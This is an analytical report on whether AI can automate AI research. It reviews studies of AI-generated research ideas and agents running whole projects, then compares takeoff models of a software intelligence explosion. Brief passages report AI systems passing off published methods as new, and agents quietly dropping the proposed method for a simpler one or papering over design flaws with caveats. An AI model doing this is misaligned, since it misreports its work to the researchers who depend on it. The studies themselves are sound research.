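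Existing methods might therefore be enough to build the system that finds the next paradigm, provided the new paradigm's benefits show up quickly in small models. Better sample efficiency is a promising target because it is easy to measure. A researcher can fix a small dataset, as Kim and colleagues did, and see which method produces the best model. AI might then find a better method simply by trying to raise its score on that test. But Cunningham and colleagues also think it plausible that AI agents will get better at such measurable work while remaining poor at major breakthroughs. A method that scored well only because it suited that particular dataset would not be a new paradigm.

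### Hanson and Yudkowsky on small and large ideas

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether intelligence depends on a few deep insights. Yudkowsky thought it did. He pointed out that human brains are quite similar to chimpanzee brains and evolved from a common ancestor in a few million years, yet only humans built a civilisation. He thought an AI project that found the right insights could likewise pull far ahead of everyone else, especially once its AI began to improve itself.

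Hanson replied that innovation rarely works like this. Most progress comes from many small improvements made by different people across many organisations. A single project can't easily pull ahead, because it would have to reproduce or outdo the work of all the others.

Evidence since then partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. By early 2026, contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records, a 32-fold gain. Muon, one of the deepest ideas, accounts for about 7% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from many other changes, most of them small, as Hanson would expect. But every contestant started with a Transformer. In comparisons that go back to earlier designs, a few large ideas account for most of the gain, as Yudkowsky would expect.

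Yudkowsky expected deep insights to make an intelligence explosion likely, but his view also suggests how one could stall. If progress depends on a few deep ideas and AI can't find the next one, even a million automated researchers might achieve little. Hanson doubted that any single project would take off, yet the small improvements he emphasised are the kind that AI can already make. If there are enough of them, and each generation of AI can make more of them than the last, the loop could run for a long time without another idea as important as the Transformer.

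## How good AI systems are at producing new ideas

An idea can be new to its readers but already published. Many promising ideas that nobody has published still fail when researchers try them. A very few ideas, such as the Transformer, start a line of work that other researchers follow for years. Most experiments on AI-generated ideas test only one of these qualities, and a good result on one is weak evidence of the others. Self-improvement mainly requires ideas that work, so an AI company can benefit from an old idea it had overlooked but not from one that only impresses reviewers.

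### What reviewers thought of AI proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, made the first large comparison of research ideas from experts and AI. They paid 49 language-technology researchers $300 each to write a project proposal on one of seven topics, such as making models' answers more factual. Every project had to involve prompting (finding better ways to instruct an existing model) so that researchers could carry it out with little computing power.

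Claude 3.5 Sonnet read summaries of related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic. The system removed near-duplicates, expanded ideas into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament, repeatedly judging which of two was better. A language model then rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in the same style to hide stylistic clues to who wrote them.

Seventy-nine experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a difference that was statistically significant in three tests. The AI proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but either difference could be due to chance.

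The experts had probably not submitted their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of an idea specially for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. Reviewers also often disagreed. When the researchers split them into two groups and compared which proposals each group ranked near the top and bottom, the groups agreed only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The novelty scores show that the AI proposals seemed unfamiliar to these reviewers, but not whether anyone had already published the ideas or whether the ideas worked.

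### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the ideas worked by having 43 researchers each carry out a proposal, assigned at random from a topic they had chosen. The AI had produced 24 of the proposals and experts the other 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments, and each wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

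The table shows the average scores for the same ideas before and after the experiments.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the AI's early advantage disappeared, but it doesn't establish that the experts had better ideas.

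Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Once they saw results, they noticed that it barely improved on a simpler technique, cost too much to run, or had never been compared with a strong alternative. Some AI proposals had also received high scores for impractical plans, such as hiring native speakers of many languages to judge a model's answers. The researchers replaced such plans with automatic scoring in six of the AI proposals and none of the human ones, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

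Both studies used a model from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Their findings about how to evaluate ideas are more likely to still apply. Scores before the experiments mostly had a weak relationship with scores afterwards, and the AI ideas that reviewers first found most exciting tended to end up rated somewhat less exciting than the rest. A claim that an AI has good ideas therefore deserves little weight if it rests only on how people or other models rate its proposals. The weak relationship also suggests that experts are not very good at predicting from written proposals which ideas will succeed.

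### Ideas that somebody had already published

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, tested whether AI-generated ideas were already in the literature. They asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents contained copied work and to look for the sources. Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals from a cheaper version of Si and colleagues' 2024 system, four were examples that Si and colleagues had published to demonstrate the original, and ten were papers by The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana.

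The experts concluded that 18 of the 50 documents either matched the method of one or two earlier papers point by point or took a large part of their method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24% of the 50 documents. Two of the four published examples were among the confirmed cases. The experts judged only two of the 50 completely original.

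The 2024 system tried to prevent this by searching an academic database for similar papers and having Claude compare each one with the proposal, but this check removed only about 1% of proposals. A paraphrase can rename every part of a method, which makes the original hard to find with a keyword search.

The experiment did not include human proposals, so it can't show whether AI copies more than people do. In the 2024 study, which did include human proposals, reviewers supported their doubts about novelty with links to existing papers in 80 of 298 reviews. An expert who looks for a predecessor to an idea will often find one. Even so, an AI that presents old methods as new could waste a laboratory's time on experiments whose results have already been published.

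### Many ideas of the same few kinds

An automated laboratory could generate millions of ideas, but many might be duplicates. Si and colleagues found that only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas Claude wrote on each topic were distinct, even though its instructions were not to repeat itself. The number of distinct ideas levelled off as the list grew. If current models behave the same way, running more copies of one adds much less to research than hiring the same number of people with different backgrounds. This would mean a low λ, the exponent on effort in the equation for research progress.

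AI-generated ideas can also be narrow in a way that a check for duplicates would miss. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) collected 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine language models and asked for a new idea. Another model then classified each idea by the gap in knowledge it addressed and the kind of contribution it proposed.

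The models proposed connecting existing research more often than the human papers did. Between 47% and 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model, started from a need to link separate areas of research, compared with only 12% of the human ideas. Combining or unifying existing methods was the main contribution in 22.5% to 38.7% of the AI ideas and 5% of the human ones. The human papers more often explained a puzzling result, measured something new or showed how a method could fail.

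Judged individually, the best models' ideas looked as good as the human ones. The automatic classifier rated how precisely each idea identified the obstacle it was meant to remove, on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and the human papers averaged 2.56. Claude's ideas also seemed slightly less generic. A reviewer reading three proposals would not notice the models' narrow range, because it is visible only across many ideas.

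The task explains some of this difference. Each model was told to look for gaps across several papers, which encourages proposals to combine them. The human ideas came from finished papers, after months of work and peer review, while the models worked only from abstracts. But models from several companies had the same bias, so a laboratory probably couldn't correct it just by mixing them.

### Agents that carry out a whole project

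Language models now run experiments as well as propose them, so researchers can test whether an AI can take an idea through to a result. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four such attempts with models from 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated ideas by combining pairs of published papers. Trehan and Chopra asked the researchers who wrote the original papers whether the ideas were good and feasible, then chose four for Claude Code to carry out.

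Three of the four projects failed. One was supposed to combine a learned model of an environment with a method for searching ahead through possible actions. Training reached a time limit after only 1% of its steps, and the agent switched to a simpler standard method, so the experiment no longer tested the idea. In another case, the agents kept comparing methods even though their version of the standard one performed 95% below its published results, which made the comparison meaningless.

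The fourth project led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author. The paper showed that a technique for catching a model's false statements does not reliably catch attempts to get around the model's safety training. The human reviewer found the work sound but thought it was original mainly in showing the limits of someone else's technique.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave stronger agents a more demanding test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They chose two papers that were under review at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and not yet public, and gave an agent the central question of each. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude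 Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

Both graders rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and some difficult repairs to their computing environment. They had also started with reasonable ideas. The graders said the agents' first hypotheses were similar to the graders' own early approaches, and one grader gave the agent's paper 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark on any criterion.

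The agents tested their ideas poorly. They began with the most ambitious hypothesis, tried it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the result was poor. They repeated this with each hypothesis until only the weakest approach was left. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the basic design, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of changing their approach.

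Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on the questions, while the agents had six days. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Both models are now behind the best available, and the team plans to run more projects with newer ones. Progress could be quick. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't fix, which did not happen.

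Some AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review. The developers of the second version of The AI Scientist submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review is also very inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

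Agents do better when a program can score the result. In a safety experiment by Wen and colleagues, cited by Kirgis and colleagues, several agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weaker one. This setup is a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen and colleagues reported that the agents outperformed humans, though the comparison was limited. The agents had to find a method, but people had already chosen the problem and how to measure success.

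### Open problems in mathematics

In mathematics, it is easier to tell whether an idea works, because a proof is either valid or not. An AI system is also less likely to have copied its solution if the problem is open, although a list of open problems may include a few that somebody has already solved in an obscure paper.

In 2025, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 Pro to work on problems posed by Paul Erdős. In comments quoted by Trehan and Chopra, they said that models could suggest plausible proof strategies but were often too confident that existing methods would be enough. They found this unsurprising because mathematicians seldom write down why an obvious approach fails or why a problem is out of reach. Training on published proofs therefore gives a model very few examples of failed approaches. In the same collection of reports, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal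 winner, said that a language model was not yet likely to come up with the main idea for solving a difficult problem.

Both comments predate the mathematical results from 2026 that Genewein and colleagues list. If those results hold up, Gowers's judgement may already be out of date. A proof-checking program can confirm that a proof has no gaps, but specialists have to compare the proof with earlier work to determine whether its central idea is new. An AI might settle an open problem with a new method, or by applying two familiar methods that nobody had tried together. It will take longer to see whether any of the methods leads to a new line of research, because other mathematicians first have to use it on other problems.

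The difference between inventing ideas and recombining old ones may matter less for AI research than for a mathematician's reputation. The Transformer, for example, combined existing ideas. An AI that could only recombine ideas might still find many useful improvements, as long as it could recognise which of the many possible combinations were worth trying.

### Having ideas and choosing between them

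*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Fifteen of them distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many thought having ideas would be harder for AI. Two thought AI could easily generate many ideas, and that the difficulty was telling the good ones from the bad.

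One doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. The student argued that experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones, and that a model tends to learn what is typical in its data instead of what is exceptional. A professor saw no such obstacle and expected AI to search through an enormous number of design choices, keep whatever improved performance, and eventually do the work of a doctoral student.

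Field and colleagues found that researchers at leading AI companies were more likely to see a clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers may know more about what is possible, but they also have more reason to be optimistic. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample was not random and can't show how common these views are.

Only two interviewees held this view, but the experiments lend it support. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested came up with promising ideas and then discarded them. In the 2024 study by Si and colleagues, one of the researchers also picked the best of the AI's proposals by hand. Only 17 of his 49 choices matched the AI's own, and his selection scored 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the AI's. The AI had produced the better ideas but hadn't ranked them highly enough.

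Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at judging finished papers than research proposals, which don't contain results. It picked the accepted paper from a pair of conference submissions 71% of the time. When Si and colleagues had it rank proposals, it agreed with the expert reviewers only 53% of the time, close to chance. The experts agreed with one another only slightly more often, so the low score was partly due to inconsistency in the reviews used as the standard.

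More recent models may be better than people at some of these judgements. Chan and colleagues report that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed and which next step in a project is worth taking. The evidence about next steps comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing the project, because earlier results narrow the options and the outcome is often clear within days.

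The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues leaves open how well AI can criticise research. The agents could ask a separate copy of the model to review their drafts, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later considered fatal, but listed them among minor complaints. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. If such a reviewer can reliably recognise good research, a company could use it to score attempts in reinforcement learning, and agents might improve quickly.

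### Measuring and training research taste

Research taste is difficult to measure because the value of an idea may take years to become clear, so researchers have tried several substitutes. Chen, Zhao and Cohan define taste as the range of problems and contributions that somebody tends to propose. Measuring this range can show that it is narrow, but not which ideas are good. A laboratory with a narrow range could still have excellent taste if it had chosen the right speciality.

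*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the ideas that human research communities pursued in four areas, including code generation and automated research. The agents fell well short of the human standard, and although collecting up to 17 times as many proposals improved the results, they levelled off well below it. The agents were better at finding the directions a community was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it went on to try.

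Models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models did, even though the later models might have seen the human work during training. General progress in AI may not have improved this skill. But a measure based on matching human ideas doesn't count good ideas that no human pursued, so a model that became more original might score worse. This is a serious problem for judging whether AI could find the next paradigm, because the measure would miss an unexpected idea.

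Another approach uses citations as a sign of quality. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential long-term impact, and describes two models trained to do this. Scientific Judge learned from citations to recognise influential work. Scientific Thinker then learned to propose ideas, which the judge scored. The judge also worked on papers from later years and from fields it had not trained on. It kept its advantage when the compared papers were similar in topic, date, authors and institutions, so it was not simply recognising famous names.

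Scientific Thinker's ideas received higher ratings for potential impact than those from other strong models. However, these ratings were made before anyone had carried out the ideas, and the work by Si and colleagues gives reason to distrust such judgements. Papers also gain citations for covering popular subjects or appearing early, as well as for having good ideas. Citations would be even less useful in an intelligence explosion, because they would build up too slowly and the most important work would stay inside a company, where nobody could cite it.

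A company could replace citations with its own records of which ideas improved its models. Those records would reflect something much closer to the taste that self-improvement requires. Si and colleagues propose a similar approach, in which a model learns from past experiments to estimate how well an untested idea will work. Such a model would still have few large decisions to learn from.

### Cheap tests as a substitute for taste

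A laboratory that can test ideas cheaply enough may not need much taste. The cost of each useful idea is:

cost per success = cost of a test ÷ share of tested ideas that work

If a test costs $1,000 and one idea in 50 works, each success costs $50,000 on average. Better judgment about which ideas to test could raise the share that work to one in ten, which would reduce the cost per success to $10,000. Lowering the cost of each test to $200 would achieve the same reduction. Andrej Karpathy's agent improved nanochat the second way, by running hundreds of cheap tests.

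Because of automation, testing an idea already takes much less human work. In the study by Si and colleagues, a researcher needed more than two working weeks to carry out one idea. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents that each ran a whole project on less than $1,500 of model use, plus the cost of the chips for their experiments. But the agents' work also showed that a cheap, hasty experiment can reject a good idea.

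Whether that matters depends on how many other ideas are available. In the table's example, a model has 200 distinct ideas on a topic, about as many as Claude produced in 2024, and ten of them are good. All ten pass a thorough test, but only two pass a quick one. For simplicity, no bad ideas pass either test.

| | Thorough test | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per idea | $1,000 | $100 |
| Total cost | $200,000 | $20,000 |
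| Good ideas found | 10 | 2 |
| Cost per good idea | $20,000 | $10,000 |

The quick test finds good ideas at half the price, so a laboratory with an endless supply of new ideas should use it and ignore the good ones it misses. With only 200 ideas, the quick test misses eight of the ten good ones, and the laboratory would then have to retest the rejected ideas or find a model that can generate different ones. Quick testing makes up for poor taste much better when the supply of distinct ideas is large.

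Someone also has to decide what to test for. An agent can try thousands of ways to make training faster, but deciding that training speed is the right target takes a different kind of judgement. Chen and colleagues note in their survey of self-improvement that better checks don't help with that choice. Kirgis and colleagues point out that trying to raise a score can't help an agent choose its hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question.

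But they admit that nobody knows how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended in this way. If most progress comes from improving scores on well-chosen metrics, people could set a few targets and let agents do the rest, and a lack of taste might slow self-improvement only a little. But if progress often depends on noticing that a target has become the wrong one, agents could waste a lot of compute pursuing targets that no longer matter.

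Testing ideas could also help AI systems develop taste, just as a researcher who has watched 50 ideas fail learns which kinds to avoid. According to Chen and colleagues, some automated systems get better results from one research campaign to the next without building up any knowledge of method, a problem they call "scientific amnesia". A company could try to fix this by training models on its complete record of experiments, including the failures that scientists rarely publish. This training should work best for small improvements, which agents can test thousands of times.

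## How takeoff models treat data and ideas

A takeoff model is a set of equations or a chain of estimates for how quickly AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Most models have no separate variable for data. They count better data as software progress and assume that a company can find enough data for whatever it trains. They usually represent new ideas by the number of researchers and the rate at which discoveries get harder. A fast takeoff in such a model is weak evidence against a shortage of data or ideas, since the model largely assumes there won't be one.

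### Models centred on compute

Tom Davidson built one of the first detailed models of takeoff in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Its central quantity is effective compute, the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and in research. That brings in more money for chips and automates more of the research on chips and software, so effective compute grows faster. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

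This model does not include data as an input. It represents new ideas as gains in efficiency, which human and automated researchers produce with diminishing returns. One idea as large as the Transformer counts the same as a hundred small ones that add up to an equal gain.

GATE, which Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, includes similar elements in a model of the whole economy. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do, automation raises output, and investors choose how much of that output to spend on chips and research. Genewein and colleagues cite it as an attempt to model how AI capabilities, the inputs they need and economic growth affect one another. GATE also has no separate stock of data.

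One could represent a data shortage in either model by assuming that full automation needs a larger training run, which would delay takeoff. But this assumption could not represent a skill that AI fails to learn at any amount of compute because nobody has recorded it.

### Models of a software explosion

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson group larger quantities of data with larger amounts of compute, as hardware. They count techniques for obtaining high-quality data as software, along with network designs, training algorithms and entirely new paradigms. When they hold hardware fixed to see whether software alone could cause an explosion, they still include improvements in data quality but mostly exclude growth in data quantity. However, they estimate r, the returns to research effort, from years in which companies had both more data and better data.

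Their single measure of software also doesn't distinguish between kinds of ideas. The loop keeps going as long as the average return stays high, whether the next doubling comes from a new paradigm or from 50 adjustments. Yet one of their comparisons suggests that a new paradigm could have very different returns. They looked at a study of algorithms in general, partly to judge how fast AI software might improve after a shift to a very different kind of AI. Close to half of the classes of algorithm had gained almost no efficiency over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year.

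Davidson and Thomas Houlden extended this approach in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025). They let r fall as software approaches a limit, and ran the model many times with different values for r, the distance to the limit and the initial speed-up from automation. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years. A low r or a nearby limit could represent a shortage of ideas, but the model has no separate variable for a shortage of data.

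Chan and colleagues discuss data at some length, but they write that their growth equation ignores possible bottlenecks from compute and data "for simplicity". Their projection of a tenfold acceleration in about a year and a half therefore assumes that no such bottleneck appears and that r stays at its estimated level.

### Research taste in *AI 2027* and its successor

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published a takeoff forecast with their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. They estimated how long each step towards superintelligence would take if people did all the research, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up research at that stage. They assumed a factor of 5 for AI that programs better than the best engineers and 25 for AI that matches the best researchers, which would cut a step that takes people ten years to about five months. In the forecast, the whole sequence from superhuman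 programmers to superintelligence takes roughly a year.

Estimating how long people would take and then applying a speed-up factor for AI could easily miss the paradigm tax, the loss of skill when AI works with techniques that no human-written material explains. People need far less material than AI does to learn a new technique, so the estimate for people includes little of this loss. A forecaster would have to lower the speed-up factor to account for it, and that factor is already a judgement.

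The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo's group released at the end of 2025, treats ideas in more detail than the other models do. Programming labour and compute determine how many experiments a company can run, and research taste determines how much it gains from each one. Better AI systems have better taste, so progress can speed up even if the number of experiments stays fixed.

Whether it does depends on how quickly taste improves. Suppose β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find, is 0.5. With a fixed number of experiments, progress accelerates only if each doubling of software efficiency raises the average value of an experiment by more than 41%. If the gain is 30%, the extra difficulty outweighs the better choices and progress slows.

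Nobody has measured that percentage. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests that some kinds of judgement are improving, but a win rate doesn't show how much more a laboratory learns per experiment. The takeoff model also has no variable for the data AI needs to learn research taste. It links taste to general capability, although companies have few records of large research decisions and AI may take longer to learn to make them than to learn to program.

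### Models in which data is an input

Cunningham and colleagues treat data as an explicit input that combines with algorithms and training compute to produce capabilities. The effect of a data shortage depends on how well the other two inputs can make up for it. If better algorithms let a model learn more from each token, the loop may stay nearly as strong. If a model needs data and effective compute in fixed proportions, better algorithms add nothing once the data runs out, and the loop stops even if r is high. Their calibration leaves data out, so it doesn't show which case is closer to the truth. They found almost no public estimates of how much AI companies spend on data.

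In the version of their model where higher output brings more chips and data, progress accelerates if:

a + y × (t + d + k) > 1

Here a is the strength of the loop through algorithms alone. Output rises in proportion to y for each added point of capability, and t and d measure how strongly capability responds to more training compute and data, respectively. The last term, k, is the gain from spending more compute on research.

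Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated the whole sum, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Their generous estimate of AI's help to engineers implies that *a* is about 0.6, and their calibration sets *t* at 6.5. If *r* is 1 and compute makes up two thirds of research spending, *k* is about 4.3. If data contributes nothing, output has to rise by about 4% for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If doubling the data is worth half as much as doubling training compute, the required rise falls to 3%.

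Both figures look far too high for the economy as a whole now. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three.

A single AI company may be able to reach the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart, and 4% a point compounds to slightly less than a doubling over that gap. The two models came out more than a year apart, and AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. However, some of that revenue comes from wider adoption rather than better models, and investors still fund much of the companies' research.

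The formula also assumes that a company with twice the output accumulates data twice as fast. This is plausible for training tasks the company can buy, at least until it runs out of experts to design them, but much less plausible for web text, which grows by at most 10% a year however much anyone spends. A feedback loop that runs through sales is also slow compared with one inside a data centre, so it would contribute little to a software explosion that lasts months.

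*Data-Driven Automation* (2025), by the economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, centres on data. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, growth from AI generates more data, which improves AI and leads to more growth. They also cite the paper for the opposite possibility, that a lack of high-quality data holds capabilities back. Both possibilities follow from treating data as something the economy produces, because that production then limits the feedback loop.

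### What a network of research fields adds

Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek generalised the growth equation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Their model has several fields of research, and discoveries in one can speed up work in another. According to Chan and colleagues, the model shows that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion, in the strict sense of infinite growth in finite time, even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

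In a network, two feedback loops can accelerate together even if each would die out alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms makes further algorithmic progress 0.9% faster, and a 1% improvement in data makes further progress on data 0.7% faster. Each loop needs more than 1% to accelerate alone, so algorithms fall short by 0.1 percentage points and data by 0.3. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in either makes progress on the other 0.2% faster. The two loops accelerate together if the product of these cross-effects is larger than the product of the shortfalls. It is, since 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04 and 0.1 × 0.3 is 0.03.

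The acceleration depends on algorithms and data each speeding up progress on the other. If only people can make better data, better algorithms no longer speed up progress on data, and the acceleration disappears. AI's ability to build training environments could therefore matter as much as its ability to improve algorithms. But nobody has measured these effects. Cunningham and colleagues' plans for future work include a model with software, hardware and data as separate research sectors, as well as research taste and the difference between more data and better data.

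Some takeoff models include two kinds of software efficiency. Better training produces a more capable model, while cheaper running lets a company use more copies of it. Cheaper running could make progress accelerate even when better training alone would not. But in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents stopped finding improvements after a few thousand dollars of spending, which suggests that adding copies soon stops producing new ideas. If that holds more widely, cheaper running will improve training less as a company spends more on running copies.

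The table compares how the models handle data and ideas.

| Model | Data | New ideas | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model | No separate variable | Research on chips and software, with diminishing returns | About three years from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks |
| GATE | No separate variable | Spending on hardware and software research | Automation raises growth, which pays for more AI |
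| Eth and Davidson | Better data counts as software, more data goes with compute | One measure covers small changes and new paradigms | Explosion if r stays above 1 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Part of software | r falls as software nears a limit | About a 60% chance of three years' progress in under one |
| *AI 2027* | No separate variable | Human research time divided by AI's speed-up | Superintelligence roughly a year after superhuman programmers |
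| AI Futures Model | No separate variable | Number of experiments and research taste | Acceleration if taste improves fast enough |
| Chan and colleagues | Left out of the equation but discussed | Research effort and r | Tenfold acceleration in about 1.5 years if r holds |
| Cunningham and colleagues | An input, which grows with output in one version | Research effort, r and AI's help to researchers | Not yet self-sustaining, but getting stronger |
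| Farboodi, Koh and Xia | Growth produces it | Not the main driver | Data speeds up growth or limits it |
| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek | Could be added as a sector | Discoveries in one field help others | Explosion possible despite some hard tasks |

### A constant handicap or a growing one

Most takeoff models have no term for data, so Davidson estimates its effect by argument. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, he concludes that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion, probably by less than a factor of two, but would not stop it from accelerating. His conclusion that it would still accelerate depends on how the difficulty added by data shortages changes over time.

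In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and each later one takes 0.933 times as long as the last. If scarce data makes every doubling take 1.5 times as long, the first takes nine months and the second takes 8.4. The ratio is still 0.933, so progress still accelerates, but the total time is also 1.5 times as long. If that multiplier grows by 5% with each doubling, the ratio rises to 0.98. If it grows by about 7%, the ratio reaches 1 and progress no longer accelerates.

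In the table, the growing handicaps start from nothing at the first doubling.

| Handicap | Length of tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 months | 3.7 years | 7.5 years |
| 50% throughout | 4.8 months | 5.6 years | 11.2 years |
| Grows 3% per doubling | 4.2 months | 4.2 years | 12.8 years |
| Grows 5% per doubling | 5.0 months | 4.6 years | 24.6 years |
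| Grows 10% per doubling | 7.6 months | 5.6 years | No finite total |

One of Davidson's two claims can hold while the other fails. If the handicap grows by 5%, progress still accelerates but the total time more than triples. Growth above about 3.6% is enough to more than double it. The scenarios in the second and last rows both take 5.6 years to reach a thousandfold gain, even though the doublings are getting shorter in one and longer in the other, so the difference could go unnoticed for years.

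In the growth equation, a constant handicap lowers the overall speed without changing r. A handicap that grows by 7% per doubling has the same effect as raising β from 0.5 to 0.6, which lowers r to 1. The loop is stronger under the average estimates that Chan and colleagues use. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so the handicap would have to grow by more than 30% per doubling to stop the acceleration.

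In a footnote, Davidson defends the constant case, in which the lack of better human data makes each step of AI improvement harder by the same amount. Once AI passes the human-quality ceiling (the level of the best data that people can easily supply), no later step can draw on better human work, so the second step loses no more than the first.

The same footnote describes a case with the opposite effect. Data may already be getting gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. Past trends would then include a small slowdown every year, which would end once AI passed the ceiling. Progress would accelerate more than expected from those trends, and r would be higher. Davidson leans towards the first version because he sees a fairly sharp difference between extracting good data from people and constructing it from scratch.

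His argument shows that the loss of human data is the same at each step, but not that replacing the data takes the same effort each time. AI has to make new tasks, solve them and check the answers, and all of this could get harder as the tasks do. For example, checkers have to become stricter as correct answers become rarer, and R-Zero stopped improving after four rounds of self-play. The paradigm tax could also grow if new techniques build on one another.

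Other evidence suggests that the handicap stays constant or shrinks. AlphaZero kept improving on games it played against itself, because the rules determined who had won. AI research also has fairly reliable checks, such as whether a new method trains a better model for the same compute. Better sample efficiency would make every later technique easier to learn. Davidson adds that reinforcement learning now gives a model one reward after hundreds or thousands of steps, so rewarding individual steps could yield much more training data per task, though this would be a one-time gain.

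He also points to 2025, when a limited supply of good web text made progress slower than it would otherwise have been, but companies kept up the overall pace by turning to reinforcement learning. This example shows that a substitute can arrive in time, though it is little evidence about whether the next one will cost more.

Companies could learn whether the handicap is constant or growing before AI takes over all the research. Suppose a company's research effort grows at a steady rate and its software efficiency triples each year. If a constant 50% handicap appears, progress drops to 67% of its old pace. Researchers then use up the easy discoveries more slowly, which partly offsets the handicap. With β at 0.5, the pace recovers to about 86% after two years. If the handicap keeps growing, the pace stays down.

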